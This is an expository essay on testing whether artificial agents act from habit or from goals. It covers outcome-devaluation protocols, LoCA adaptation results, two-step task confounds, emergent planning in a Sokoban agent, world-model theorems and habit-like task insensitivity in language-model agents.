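Replay makes a devaluation test harder to interpret, because the result can depend on how much time the agent has between learning that the outcome is worthless and choosing. The same agent could fail immediately after the devaluation and pass after a rest. Passing would show that the agent had used knowledge of the outcome at some point, but not that it represented the outcome when it acted. Rolls's intervening state is supposed to guide the action itself, so an agent that passed only because of earlier replay would lack that state when it chose.

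### Planning part of the way

Many agents, including AlphaGo, plan a few steps ahead and then use stored values for later steps. Kool and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues that found this pattern in people. In a task with three steps, people planned as far as the second step but relied on stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for the second step as well.

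Whether such an agent passes a devaluation test can depend on how far ahead it plans. If an agent in the box plans only as far as chamber A and then uses a stored value for the chamber, it will keep pressing L after the experimenter devalues the sucrose somewhere else. If it plans one step further, to the sucrose, it will stop. It would be odd to say the agent has a goal in one case and only a habit in the other when the only difference is one step of planning. The same agent can be goal-directed about its nearer outcomes and habitual about its later ones.

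Stored values can also determine which goal a person pursues. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris argued in 2015 that people can't evaluate every possible goal by planning, so they choose goals that have been rewarding before and then plan how to reach them. A journalist may seek interviews every day because this has worked well in the past, but has to plan differently to interview a president than a political dissident. Cushman and Morris found evidence for this way of choosing goals in a modified version of the two-step task that Gillan and colleagues also adapted. If an experimenter made interviews worthless, the journalist might keep seeking them out of habit, while still planning carefully how to get each one. It is unclear from Rolls's account whether emotion should accompany a goal that someone chooses by habit but pursues flexibly.

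## How would an outcome-devaluation test be run on an artificial agent?

An agent with a model can fail a devaluation test if it plans one step too few, and an agent that looks up stored values can pass if it has rehearsed beforehand. Researchers therefore have to run the test, because they can't predict the result from the label "model-based" or "model-free". Programs are in some ways easier to test than rats, because an experimenter can copy an agent exactly, stop it learning and inspect the numbers it has stored, but making an outcome worthless to a program is harder.

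### A protocol for the two levers

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a machine version of the test as part of a design for studying compulsive behaviour. With some checks added from the animal experiments, a version for the box with two levers could go like this:

1. Let the agent observe which food it gets as well as the reward. In chamber A it should see sucrose and receive a reward of 1. If it received only the 1, it would have no way to represent sucrose as an outcome.
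2. Make identical copies of an untrained agent. Train one until it reliably presses L, and another for many times longer.
3. Copy each trained agent again. Put one copy directly into chamber A, away from the levers, with the reward for sucrose set to 0, and let it learn. Put the other copy there for the same time with the reward still at 1. If the agent can use language, the experimenter can instead tell one copy that sucrose is now worthless.
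4. Check that the devaluation worked, for example by reading off the reward that the agent's model predicts for sucrose or the value it has stored for chamber A.
5. Return every copy to the levers and freeze its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Withhold the foods and rewards too, because an agent with a memory of recent events can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Record many choices, since many agents choose partly at random.
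6. Find out what each copy has learned about which lever earns which food. Ask it if it can answer, or check whether its model predicts sucrose after L.
7. Switch learning back on and let each copy work for the real outcomes. If a copy still never changes its choice, it may have stopped learning altogether.

Suppose the briefly trained agent presses L on 95% of runs without devaluation and on 10% after it, while the agent with long training presses L on 98% and 90%. Devaluation cut pressing by 85 percentage points in the first agent and by 8 in the second, so overtraining reduced the effect of devaluation by 77 points. If both agents have learned that L earns sucrose, this is good evidence that long training produced a habit. If devaluation makes no difference to either agent, long training can't be the reason.

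*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports this pattern in a simulated agent. The agent changed its choice right after devaluation if it had been trained for 40 trials, but not if it had been trained for 240. After 240 trials, its stored values for the two options hardly overlapped, so it had little to gain from spending time planning.

Researchers who model animal behaviour often use devaluation in this way. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls reproducing the effect a key validation for models of how habitual and goal-directed control interact. But these researchers build a habit system into the agent from the start. Their simulations show that a design can produce habits, but they don't test whether an agent built to play games or run errands has any.

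### Making an outcome worthless to a program

When a rat falls ill after eating pellets, its own reaction to pellets changes. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from code outside the agent, so setting the reward for sucrose to 0 changes the agent's environment but not the agent. Even a perfect planner will keep pressing L until it gets sucrose again, much like the rats that needed a second taste.

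Many agents are trained with rewards, then deployed with fixed weights and no reward signal. Changing the reward code after that has no effect on the agent. The experimenter can instead resume training briefly with the changed reward, or change something the agent observes, such as its instructions. These methods test slightly different abilities. An agent might use an instruction about sucrose well but be slow to learn from sucrose that no longer gives a reward.

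Some agents also have no input from which they could learn that an outcome has been devalued. If a program sees only the levers and receives only a score, then once its weights are frozen it cannot learn that sucrose is worthless. It will keep pressing L whether it is habitual or goal-directed, so the test cannot distinguish the two. In the same way, we can't conclude that a person is acting from habit if they keep collecting coins because nobody has told them the coins have lost their value.

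An experimenter can give an agent something like hunger, such as a number that falls when it eats and determines how much reward the next meal brings. The experimenter can then devalue the food by feeding the agent, but this test may be too easy to pass. If the agent met every level of hunger during training, it could have stored one value for L when hungry and another when full. It would then stop pressing when full just by looking up the second value.

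Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, took a different approach to the problem, using a simulated robot that navigates from camera images. The robot forms a habitual intention from what it currently sees, and a goal-directed one by searching for an intention that should lead to a goal image. It combines the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It picks the goal image from its memories of the places that earned the most reward. To devalue one exit of a T-shaped maze, the researchers set the reward there to zero and updated the reward in the robot's memory as well, which can't be done with a rat. The robot kept learning afterwards, so a later change in its route could have come from new practice as well as from planning.

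Long training of an agent is also an imperfect match for overtraining in animals. Developers often reduce an agent's exploration and learning rate as training goes on, and neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn. An agent that keeps pressing L after very long training may have become unable to learn anything new, so the protocol ends by switching learning back on to check for this.

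### Schulz and Scheuber's proposed experiment

Schulz and Scheuber ask when an experiment on an AI agent can be evidence about a psychiatric condition in people. Their example is compulsivity, in which someone repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. De Wit and colleagues think people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep responding for devalued outcomes because their goal-directed control is weak, and these patients have a poor record of which response earns which outcome. Alternatively, their habits may be too strong, because a direct pathway from cue to response overrides what they know. Schulz and Scheuber leave out Miller and colleagues' theory that habits come from repetition, since it predicts the same results in this experiment as the excess-habit explanation.

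In Schulz and Scheuber's design, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change. The agent is then tested without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber note that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its choices alone are weak evidence of how it made them. They therefore compare the theories on three results.

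| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Silencing the direct pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | The agent responds for the devalued outcome about equally after both | Impaired | The agent still responds for the devalued outcome |
| Excess habit | The agent responds for the devalued outcome only after long training | Intact | The agent becomes sensitive to devaluation again |

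Silencing means switching off part of the agent's network while keeping its input the same. This parallels experiments in which damage to the outer dorsal striatum made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again.

The other two comparisons are less reliable if the agent is a language model. Such a model has learned from text that includes descriptions of how people with habits behave, so it could keep responding for a devalued outcome because that text makes the response likely. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would use a told copy, which is the same agent without the training on the task. It reads a description of the training history and then takes the same test. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the description was enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment can't show that training created a habit. A difference between them would mean that training did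 something the description didn't. The experimenter must first confirm on another task that the told copy can use such a description, since a small model might fail to follow it.

The experimenters would also ask at least two language models from other developers to predict the results in advance. If these models predict the pattern that excess habit should produce, then finding that pattern isn't evidence of excess habit. Silencing avoids this difficulty because the agent reads the same input before and after, so its training text gives no reason to expect a change in its response.

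This is a proposal, and Schulz and Scheuber report no results from it. They reviewed 43 published studies that use psychiatric terms for machines or induce comparable states in them, and found none on a text-trained machine that used a told copy or measured a forecast.

Silencing works only if the experimenter can tell the habit pathway from the goal-directed one, and in an ordinary neural network there may be no such division. Some developers build it in. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe a simulated person that runs on a language model and has a separate controller for each. The habitual controller retrieves actions that match a cue in the surroundings. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to predict what each action would lead to and scores the result against the current goal. A third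 component then picks the action with the highest total:

total = w × goal score + (1 − w) × habit strength

The weight w on the goal score falls when the simulated person is stressed, tired or busy, and habit strength gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Suppose w is 0.3. A habitual action with a goal score of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.9 totals 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. A useful action with a goal score of 1 and a habit strength of 0 totals only 0.3, so the agent chooses the habitual one. If an experimenter sets all habit strengths to 0, the totals become 0.03 and 0.3, and the agent chooses the useful action. Bao and colleagues assigned the agent's habits instead of having it acquire them by practice. They collected 571 everyday habits from earlier research and had a language model choose which ones each simulated person should have, and how strongly. An experimenter could therefore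 switch off the agent's habits but couldn't use it to test whether long training creates them.

By the table's criteria, a simple model-free agent resembles an agent with weak goal-directed control more than one with excess habit. A Q-learning agent in the box keeps pressing L after devaluation whether its training was brief or long. It has no record of which food each lever earns. Unlike an overtrained rat, which had a goal and stopped acting on it, the agent never represented a goal. It also has no goal-directed part that could take over if someone silenced its stored values.

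### When the reward changes in one place

Researchers have already run a close relative of the devaluation test, called local change adaptation (LoCA). Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced it in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), modelling it on experiments that look for model-based behaviour in animals and people.

The agent moves around an environment with two end points, T1 and T2. At first, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and the agent trains until it heads for T1 from almost everywhere. The experimenter then lowers the reward at T1 to 1. From this point the agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it learns about the new reward but gets no fresh experience of the rest of the environment. The zone serves the same purpose as chamber A in the box. The agent should now head for T2 from almost anywhere outside the zone, although it has not left the zone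 since the change.

The discount factor has to be close to 1 for the test to work. Van Seijen and colleagues used 0.97 in one of their environments, a grid of 25 by 4 squares. At that value, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 as long as it is no more than 22 steps further away (4 × 0.97²² ≈ 2.05). So an agent should prefer T1 in nearly every square before the change, and T2 in nearly every square after it.

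In the original version, the agent then trained in the whole environment, and the researchers paused regularly to see how often it reached T2 from a starting point near the middle. They measured the shortfall as regret:

regret = Σ (1 − fraction of test runs that reached T2) × training steps between tests

If the tests came every 1,000 steps and the fractions were 0, 0.5 and then 1, the regret would be 1,000 + 500 + 0 = 1,500. An agent that had worked out the consequences of the change before this phase would have a regret of 0. These are the results for the grid, where Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method that updates many of its recent choices at once:

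| Agent | Regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Model-based, with thorough planning at each step | 0 |
| Model-based, updating only the value of its current state | 1.7 |
| Model-based, with a model that predicts two steps ahead | 24.9 |
| Model-based, with a model that predicts five steps ahead | 34.8 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 39.5 |

The agents did not all use the same learning rate, so small differences in regret mean little. But the thorough planner's regret stayed at 0 even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. The same change raised the regret of Sarsa(λ) to about 135,000 steps. This is useful for a devaluation test because a slow learner with a good model won't look like an agent without one.

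Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that had set records on Atari games and that learns its own model and searches with it. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak cart must build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of about 2,200 steps, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero therefore adapted faster, but it fell well short of an ideal planner on a very simple problem. They also tried PlaNet, which learns to predict camera images and plans with those predictions, but it couldn't learn the task, so it gave no result.

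### Why agents with a model failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). Almost any agent will eventually switch to T2 once it can train in the whole environment, so the speed of the switch is weak evidence about planning. They instead tested agents with frozen weights while training was still confined to the zone around T1, and measured only whether each agent came close to the best possible score. They used the extra phase of training in the whole environment to check that the agent could learn the new task at all.

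Three model-based agents learned the grid equally well, but only one adapted. It updated the value of a randomly chosen state at every step, so what it learned about T1 gradually spread through its model to the whole grid. Another agent updated only the state it was in, so it never revised the values of states outside the zone, even though its model contained everything it needed to do so. The third agent's model predicted where it would be two steps later, and those predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as it had when it was heading for T1. An agent with the successor representation would probably fail for the same reason, although it passes the simpler test in the box, where each lever leads directly to its own outcome.

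Sarsa(λ) scored better after the change than the two model-based agents that failed, because it kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Total reward after devaluation is therefore a poor measure of how goal-directed an agent is, and the experimenter has to look at where the agent goes.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains its policy on imagined experience, on a task where a two-jointed arm must reach a target. Neither adapted to the change in reward. Both learn from a large store of past experience, which was still full of episodes in which T1 gave a reward of 4. DreamerV2's model still predicted too much reward at T1. Emptying the store when the reward changed corrected that prediction, but the model could then no longer predict rewards elsewhere, because it was training only on experience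 from the zone around T1.

In an animal experiment, these failures would have different interpretations. When DreamerV2 still predicts too much reward at T1, the devaluation hasn't worked, just as it hasn't worked on a person who still wants the M&Ms. When DreamerV2 has forgotten the rest of the environment, it resembles a subject who no longer knows what its actions lead to. Only an agent with a correct model and outdated values has something close to a habit, if habits are stored values, as Daw and colleagues proposed. A researcher who saw only the agents' choices could mistake all three failures for habits.

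The failures can be fixed. Wan and colleagues altered an older design based on Sutton's Dyna so that it rehearsed from states it had recently visited. It adapted well in a version of Mountain Car, but a version with neural networks still failed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, then changed how agents discard old experience. When new experience arrives, their method deletes the oldest experience from nearby states and keeps the rest. The agent therefore loses its outdated memories of T1 but keeps its memories of the way to T2. With this change, a neural-network version of Dyna could adapt, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 did much better, though none of these agents was told that the reward had changed.

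Some agents, including those based on Dyna, pass by rehearsing, and the LoCA test gives them plenty of time to do so before the researchers check their behaviour. Testing an agent immediately after devaluation, and again after a pause, would help show whether it depends on this rehearsal.

LoCA also changes only a reward, and only in one place. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites the results as evidence that having a model and searching with it doesn't ensure that an agent will revise what is outdated and keep what is still true. It adds that the test is narrow, partly because the agent starts afresh after every episode instead of having to keep going in a changing world. These studies also didn't compare brief with long training, so they don't show whether any of the agents would have been goal-directed earlier in training.

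### Habits that look like plans

A sophisticated habit can also make an agent look goal-directed when it isn't. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this for the two-step task, which Gillan and colleagues adapted to measure how much people planned.

Call the choices A and B and the places they usually lead to *a* and *b*. A planner that picks A but lands in *b* and wins will tend to switch to B. But an agent could also learn a fixed response to each result of the previous trial:

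| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

An agent can produce the planner's pattern with these four responses, without predicting where A or B leads. It can learn them by model-free methods if it treats the last result as part of its current state. Akam and colleagues simulated such an agent. They also simulated one that inferred from past rewards which place was currently better and had a fixed choice for each case. The usual analyses classed both as model-based.

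The fixed responses also earn rewards. Akam and colleagues used a simplified task in which each action leads to its usual place on 80% of trials, and the better place gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. If *a* is the better place, A earns a reward with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B with a probability of only 0.32. After a lot of practice, a subject can learn that a reward in *a* predicts that A is the better choice. Long training, which is supposed to turn planning into habit, could therefore also produce a habit that looks like planning.

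An agent has less reason to plan in the original task than in the simplified version. In the original, Akam and colleagues' simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, barely more than the 50% expected from random choices. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But in that version even the model-free agent appeared to plan when the researchers looked only at whether it repeated its last choice, because its values at the start of a trial were correlated with what happened during the trial. An existing correction to the analysis removes this error but doesn't expose the more elaborate habits.

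Akam and colleagues describe outcome devaluation as the traditional gold standard for showing that a subject predicts the specific outcome of its action. Goal-directed control is harder to imitate in this test because a rat usually meets the devalued pellet for the first time in the experiment and has had no chance to learn a response to that situation. An artificial agent may have trained on millions of episodes, some of which may have included worthless outcomes. If a light in the box has often signalled that sucrose earns nothing, a model-free agent can store a value of 0 for L and 0.5 for R when the light is on. When the light comes on in the test, the agent presses R and seems to have worked out that L leads to something worthless.

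*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy for the two-step task. The experimenters occasionally reversed which choice usually led to which place, so that no fixed response to the last reward would stay correct for long. The same idea works in the box. After training, the experimenter swaps the foods and lets the agent press both levers with the light off until it learns that R now earns sucrose and L earns the pellet. When the light comes on, an agent that relies on the old response will press R and get the worthless sucrose, while an agent that predicts what each lever brings will press L.

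## Can an agent trained without a model still act toward goals?

The tests in the box measure behavior, so an agent can pass them even if its designers never gave it a model. "Model-free" describes how an agent learns from reward, but training a large neural network this way can produce computations that nobody programmed, and some of these may predict the consequences of actions. The standard pairing of model-free learning with habit doesn't cover this case, because it concerns agents that store little more than a value for each action.

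### A network that learns how to learn

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and so keeps a memory of recent events. At each step the network received an observation, its last action and the reward for that action. In the simplest task it chose between left and right, and each option paid off with a probability that changed from one episode to the next. A model-free rule slowly adjusted the network's weights over many episodes.

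The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It still learned, trying both options and gradually settling on the better one about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this kind of choice. The training rule works by changing weights, so this learning happened instead in the network's activity, which carried information about earlier choices and rewards from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning procedure produces another.

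The way a trained network learns can differ a lot from the rule that trained it. In one simulation, payoffs were stable for a while and then fluctuated. The trained network adjusted its choices faster when payoffs fluctuated, as people do, and its learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the training rule's 0.00005.

In another version, the two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so if left was rarely rewarded, right was often rewarded. A network trained on these problems found the better option sooner than one trained on unrelated probabilities. A model-free rule had trained it to use the link between the two options. Rolls's monkeys seem to use a similar link when they switch images after a single unrewarded choice.

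### The two-step task

Researchers often detect planning with the two-step task, which Daw and others introduced in 2011 and Gillan and colleagues adapted for their study. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* describes a version for macaques. The subject chooses between A and B. Each choice usually leads to its own second screen (a "common" trial) but sometimes leads to the other's (a "rare" trial).

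The signature of planning lies in whether the subject repeats its first choice on the next trial.

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common screen, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common screen, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare screen, reward | repeat | switch |
| Rare screen, no reward | switch | repeat |

The two differ only after rare trials. If A led by chance to B's usual screen and earned nothing there, that is a reason to avoid B, so the planner stays with A. A simple index captures the difference:

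planning index = (repeats after common + reward) + (repeats after rare + no reward) − (repeats after common + no reward) − (repeats after rare + reward)

Each term is a proportion of trials. Suppose a model-free learner repeats its choice 80% of the time after a reward and 40% of the time otherwise. Its index is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. A planner that repeats its choice 80% of the time in the two cases where it should and 40% of the time in the other two has an index of 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8.

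In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), some of the same researchers had already given a recurrent network a version of this task in which planning had more advantage over model-free choice. They trained the weights with a model-free method, but the standard analysis classed the network as model-based. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance, so it depended on seeing recent rewards. The 2018 theory includes this result, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists it among the findings the theory explains.

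This result does not settle the question. Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern with four fixed responses to the last trial, and a network that receives its last action and reward as input has the information it needs to learn those responses. *Learning to reinforcement learn* calls the behaviour model-based only under the standard interpretation.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reports experiments suggesting that the network's activity works as a belief state, a running estimate of facts about the task that the agent can't observe directly. In the two-step task, the most useful hidden fact is which screen currently gives more reward. On this account, the network infers something about its world, but it may then make a fixed choice for each conclusion, as one of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents did,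 without predicting where A or B leads.

Such a network's behaviour in the box with two levers would depend on its training, even if the model-free learning rule were the same. If the worth of sucrose had varied between episodes, the network would have been rewarded for checking it. After one visit to chamber A with worthless sucrose, it could then press R, even with its weights frozen throughout. If sucrose had been worth 1 in every training episode, checking would have brought no benefit, and the network would probably keep pressing L.

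### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

Since behaviour leaves this ambiguity, some researchers look inside the network. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Looking ahead is valuable because the player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent for such puzzles that has no explicit model and learns by a model-free method. Its recurrent layers preserve the layout of the board, with a patch of memory for each square, and run several rounds of computation before each move. The agent rivalled systems built to plan. Later researchers found that it solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute. This suggests that it plans, but a network could also use the time to apply elaborate rules of thumb.

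In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans directly in an agent of this type, which they trained on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's activity, to test whether the agent's memory for each square contained information about the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. A probe with only 160 parameters predicted these directions far better from the network's memory than from the board, so the network had computed most of this information itself.

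When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. In some puzzles the agent began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

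Probes show that information is present but not that the agent uses it, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans. They designed puzzles that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. During play, they altered the agent's memory so that it encoded "never" for squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, a move along that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

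| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, decoded directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, decoded directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely between runs, but the decoded directions worked better in every layer. The agent also began to benefit from extra computing time at about the point in training when these representations became accurate. These results are strong evidence that the decoded plans help control the agent's actions, and that the agent isn't simply choosing the move with the highest stored value.

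Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence is weakest for evaluation, because it consists mostly of examples in which the agent abandoned a poor route. They found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

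Planning in Sokoban also differs from goal-directed action as Dolan and Dayan define it. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent represented the outcomes of its actions, but not whether it was sensitive to their value, because their interventions changed the agent's route and never the value of reaching a target. A devaluation test would make one target worthless, show the agent this outside the puzzle, and check whether its decoded plans stopped leading to that target.

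### Must a general agent contain a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, an experimenter can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone. This holds however the agent was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent receives a goal as input, either a sequence of subgoals such as "reach this state, then that one" or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum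 failure rate.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a spaceship flies to its usual planet on 70% of trips, and an experimenter asks the agent for ten flights. The agent succeeds if it first presses one button and the usual planet then comes up more than *k* times, or if it first presses the other button and the planet comes up at most *k* times. With *k* = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and is the better bet. With *k* = 7, "more than 7" has only a 38% chance. A good agent therefore changes buttons between 6 and 7, which lets the experimenter estimate that the probability is about 0.7 without the agent having to state it.

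Competent agents can still make some mistakes, so the estimate has an error, which the theorem limits:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true probability P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues conclude that even a model-free method must learn a model to produce a general agent.

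The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues also proved that such an agent need not contain a model, even if it is optimal. The box with two levers is close to this case. If an agent presses L whenever someone asks it for sucrose, its choice shows that L is the better lever for sucrose, but not how reliably L delivers it.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a model exists in the policy. In principle, an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could extract the same model from it. An agent that chose by looking up entries in this table would still respond correctly if asked for a pellet instead of sucrose, so its behaviour would look goal-directed even though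 it didn't work out the consequences when choosing.

Many agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. A Q-learning agent in the box learns to maximize one fixed reward and takes no goal as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Real agents also tend to do well at some goals and very badly at others. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, provided that the agents did well on average at long goals.

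*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a model recovered from an agent's choices can fit those choices and still be wrong about the environment if the agent isn't competent across the goals it could reach. In such cases, the experimenter has to check the model against the environment, because observing the agent isn't enough.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that the agent need only succeed at goals with two alternatives. That set is much smaller than the one the original theorem covers, though it still grows exponentially with depth.

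### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models seem natural candidates for the theorem because they take goals written in ordinary language as input. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Many then train it further with rewards, usually with a model-free method that directly adjusts the policy to make successful outputs more likely. These agents can also use software tools or act in a simulated environment.

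Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found an early sign of planning in 2023, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with tasks from cognitive psychology. In a written version of the two-step task, the model's choices showed the signature of model-based learning. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the result has the same weakness as the recurrent network's, because the model had access to the earlier trials when it chose. The problem that Schulz and Scheuber raise for text-trained models also applies. The two-step task is common in psychology, so GPT-3 could have read about it, and only controls such as a told copy would help to distinguish planning from the use of what it had read.

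Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly through reward training and sometimes corrects itself partway through. This looks like evaluating and revising a plan, but the written reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not determine what the model does next.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained without a model sometimes don't act toward goals. They tested agents in three text environments: doing household chores, running science experiments and shopping online. In one test they replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the record of earlier actions. The agents could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five models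 tested, still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop.

Agents were more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household environment, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in such situations, such as when it was holding an object and had just arrived at a place to put it. It acted in 28.9% of responses when it still had to choose an object or destination.

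This test doesn't rule out that the agents were pursuing goals they had inferred. A person who finds a half-completed order might likewise guess what the customer wants and finish it. One model, Qwen3.5-Plus, made a poor decision when it reasoned that the grey curtains it had chosen earlier were probably what the user had asked for, and bought them.

Another of Liu and colleagues' tests more closely resembles an experiment on habit. They fine-tuned seven smaller models to reproduce recorded actions from successful runs. They then changed the task, but not the situation, so that the recorded action was wrong, and counted how often each model still took it. In the household environment, Qwen3-8B took the recorded action in 0.6% of responses before fine-tuning and 14.3% after 800 training steps. For Ministral-8B, the rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. The rate increased in most of the 21 combinations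 of model and environment, though Qwen3-4B improved slightly in the shop.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reward training on one small model, Qwen3-4B. After 200 updates, the share of wrong old actions had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in the household environment, from 0.5% to 2.6% in the science environment, and from 10.0% to 34.8% in the shop.

Asking for explicit reasoning didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action, and the old actions still became more common. In one case the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then it put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

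This resembles habit in that a familiar situation prompts an action that no longer serves the goal, and the tendency grows with training, as it does in rats. The model that restated the task had the relevant information but didn't act on it, like Bouton's overtrained rats.

Liu and colleagues changed what the agent was supposed to achieve rather than making an outcome worthless. In the box, this would be like training an agent to fetch sucrose and then asking it for a pellet, while sucrose kept its value. An agent could ignore the new request and still stop fetching sucrose if sucrose became worthless.

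Most of the training consisted of copying recorded actions without any reward. That fits Miller and colleagues' view that habits come from repetition better than it fits the idea that habits are stored values. But a rat's habit depends on its own history with a particular lever, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol followed cues in environments where Liu and colleagues had not trained it. It may have been continuing a sequence that its earlier training had made plausible.

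Liu and colleagues propose that when the situation already predicts the recorded action, training rewards a model for producing that action, so the model can learn to do so without using the task. During fine-tuning, the models' attention to the words of the task fell overall, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but a change in training gives the explanation some support. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's predictions dependent on the task, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often, and its average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

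### The training rule and the trained agent

A Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table chooses using only those values, so the learning rule determines how it acts. In a neural network, the stored policy is itself a computation, so choosing an action can involve inferring which option currently gives more reward, as in Wang and colleagues' network, or building a route to a target, as in the Sokoban agent.

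The same model-free rule can also strengthen responses to context at the expense of the task, as it did in Qwen3-4B. What a network learns depends partly on whether shortcuts work during training. Players who don't look ahead do badly in Sokoban, as do agents that ignore recent rewards when payoffs change, as in Wang and colleagues' work. But when an agent trains on recorded actions that always suit the situation, it can ignore its instructions without penalty.

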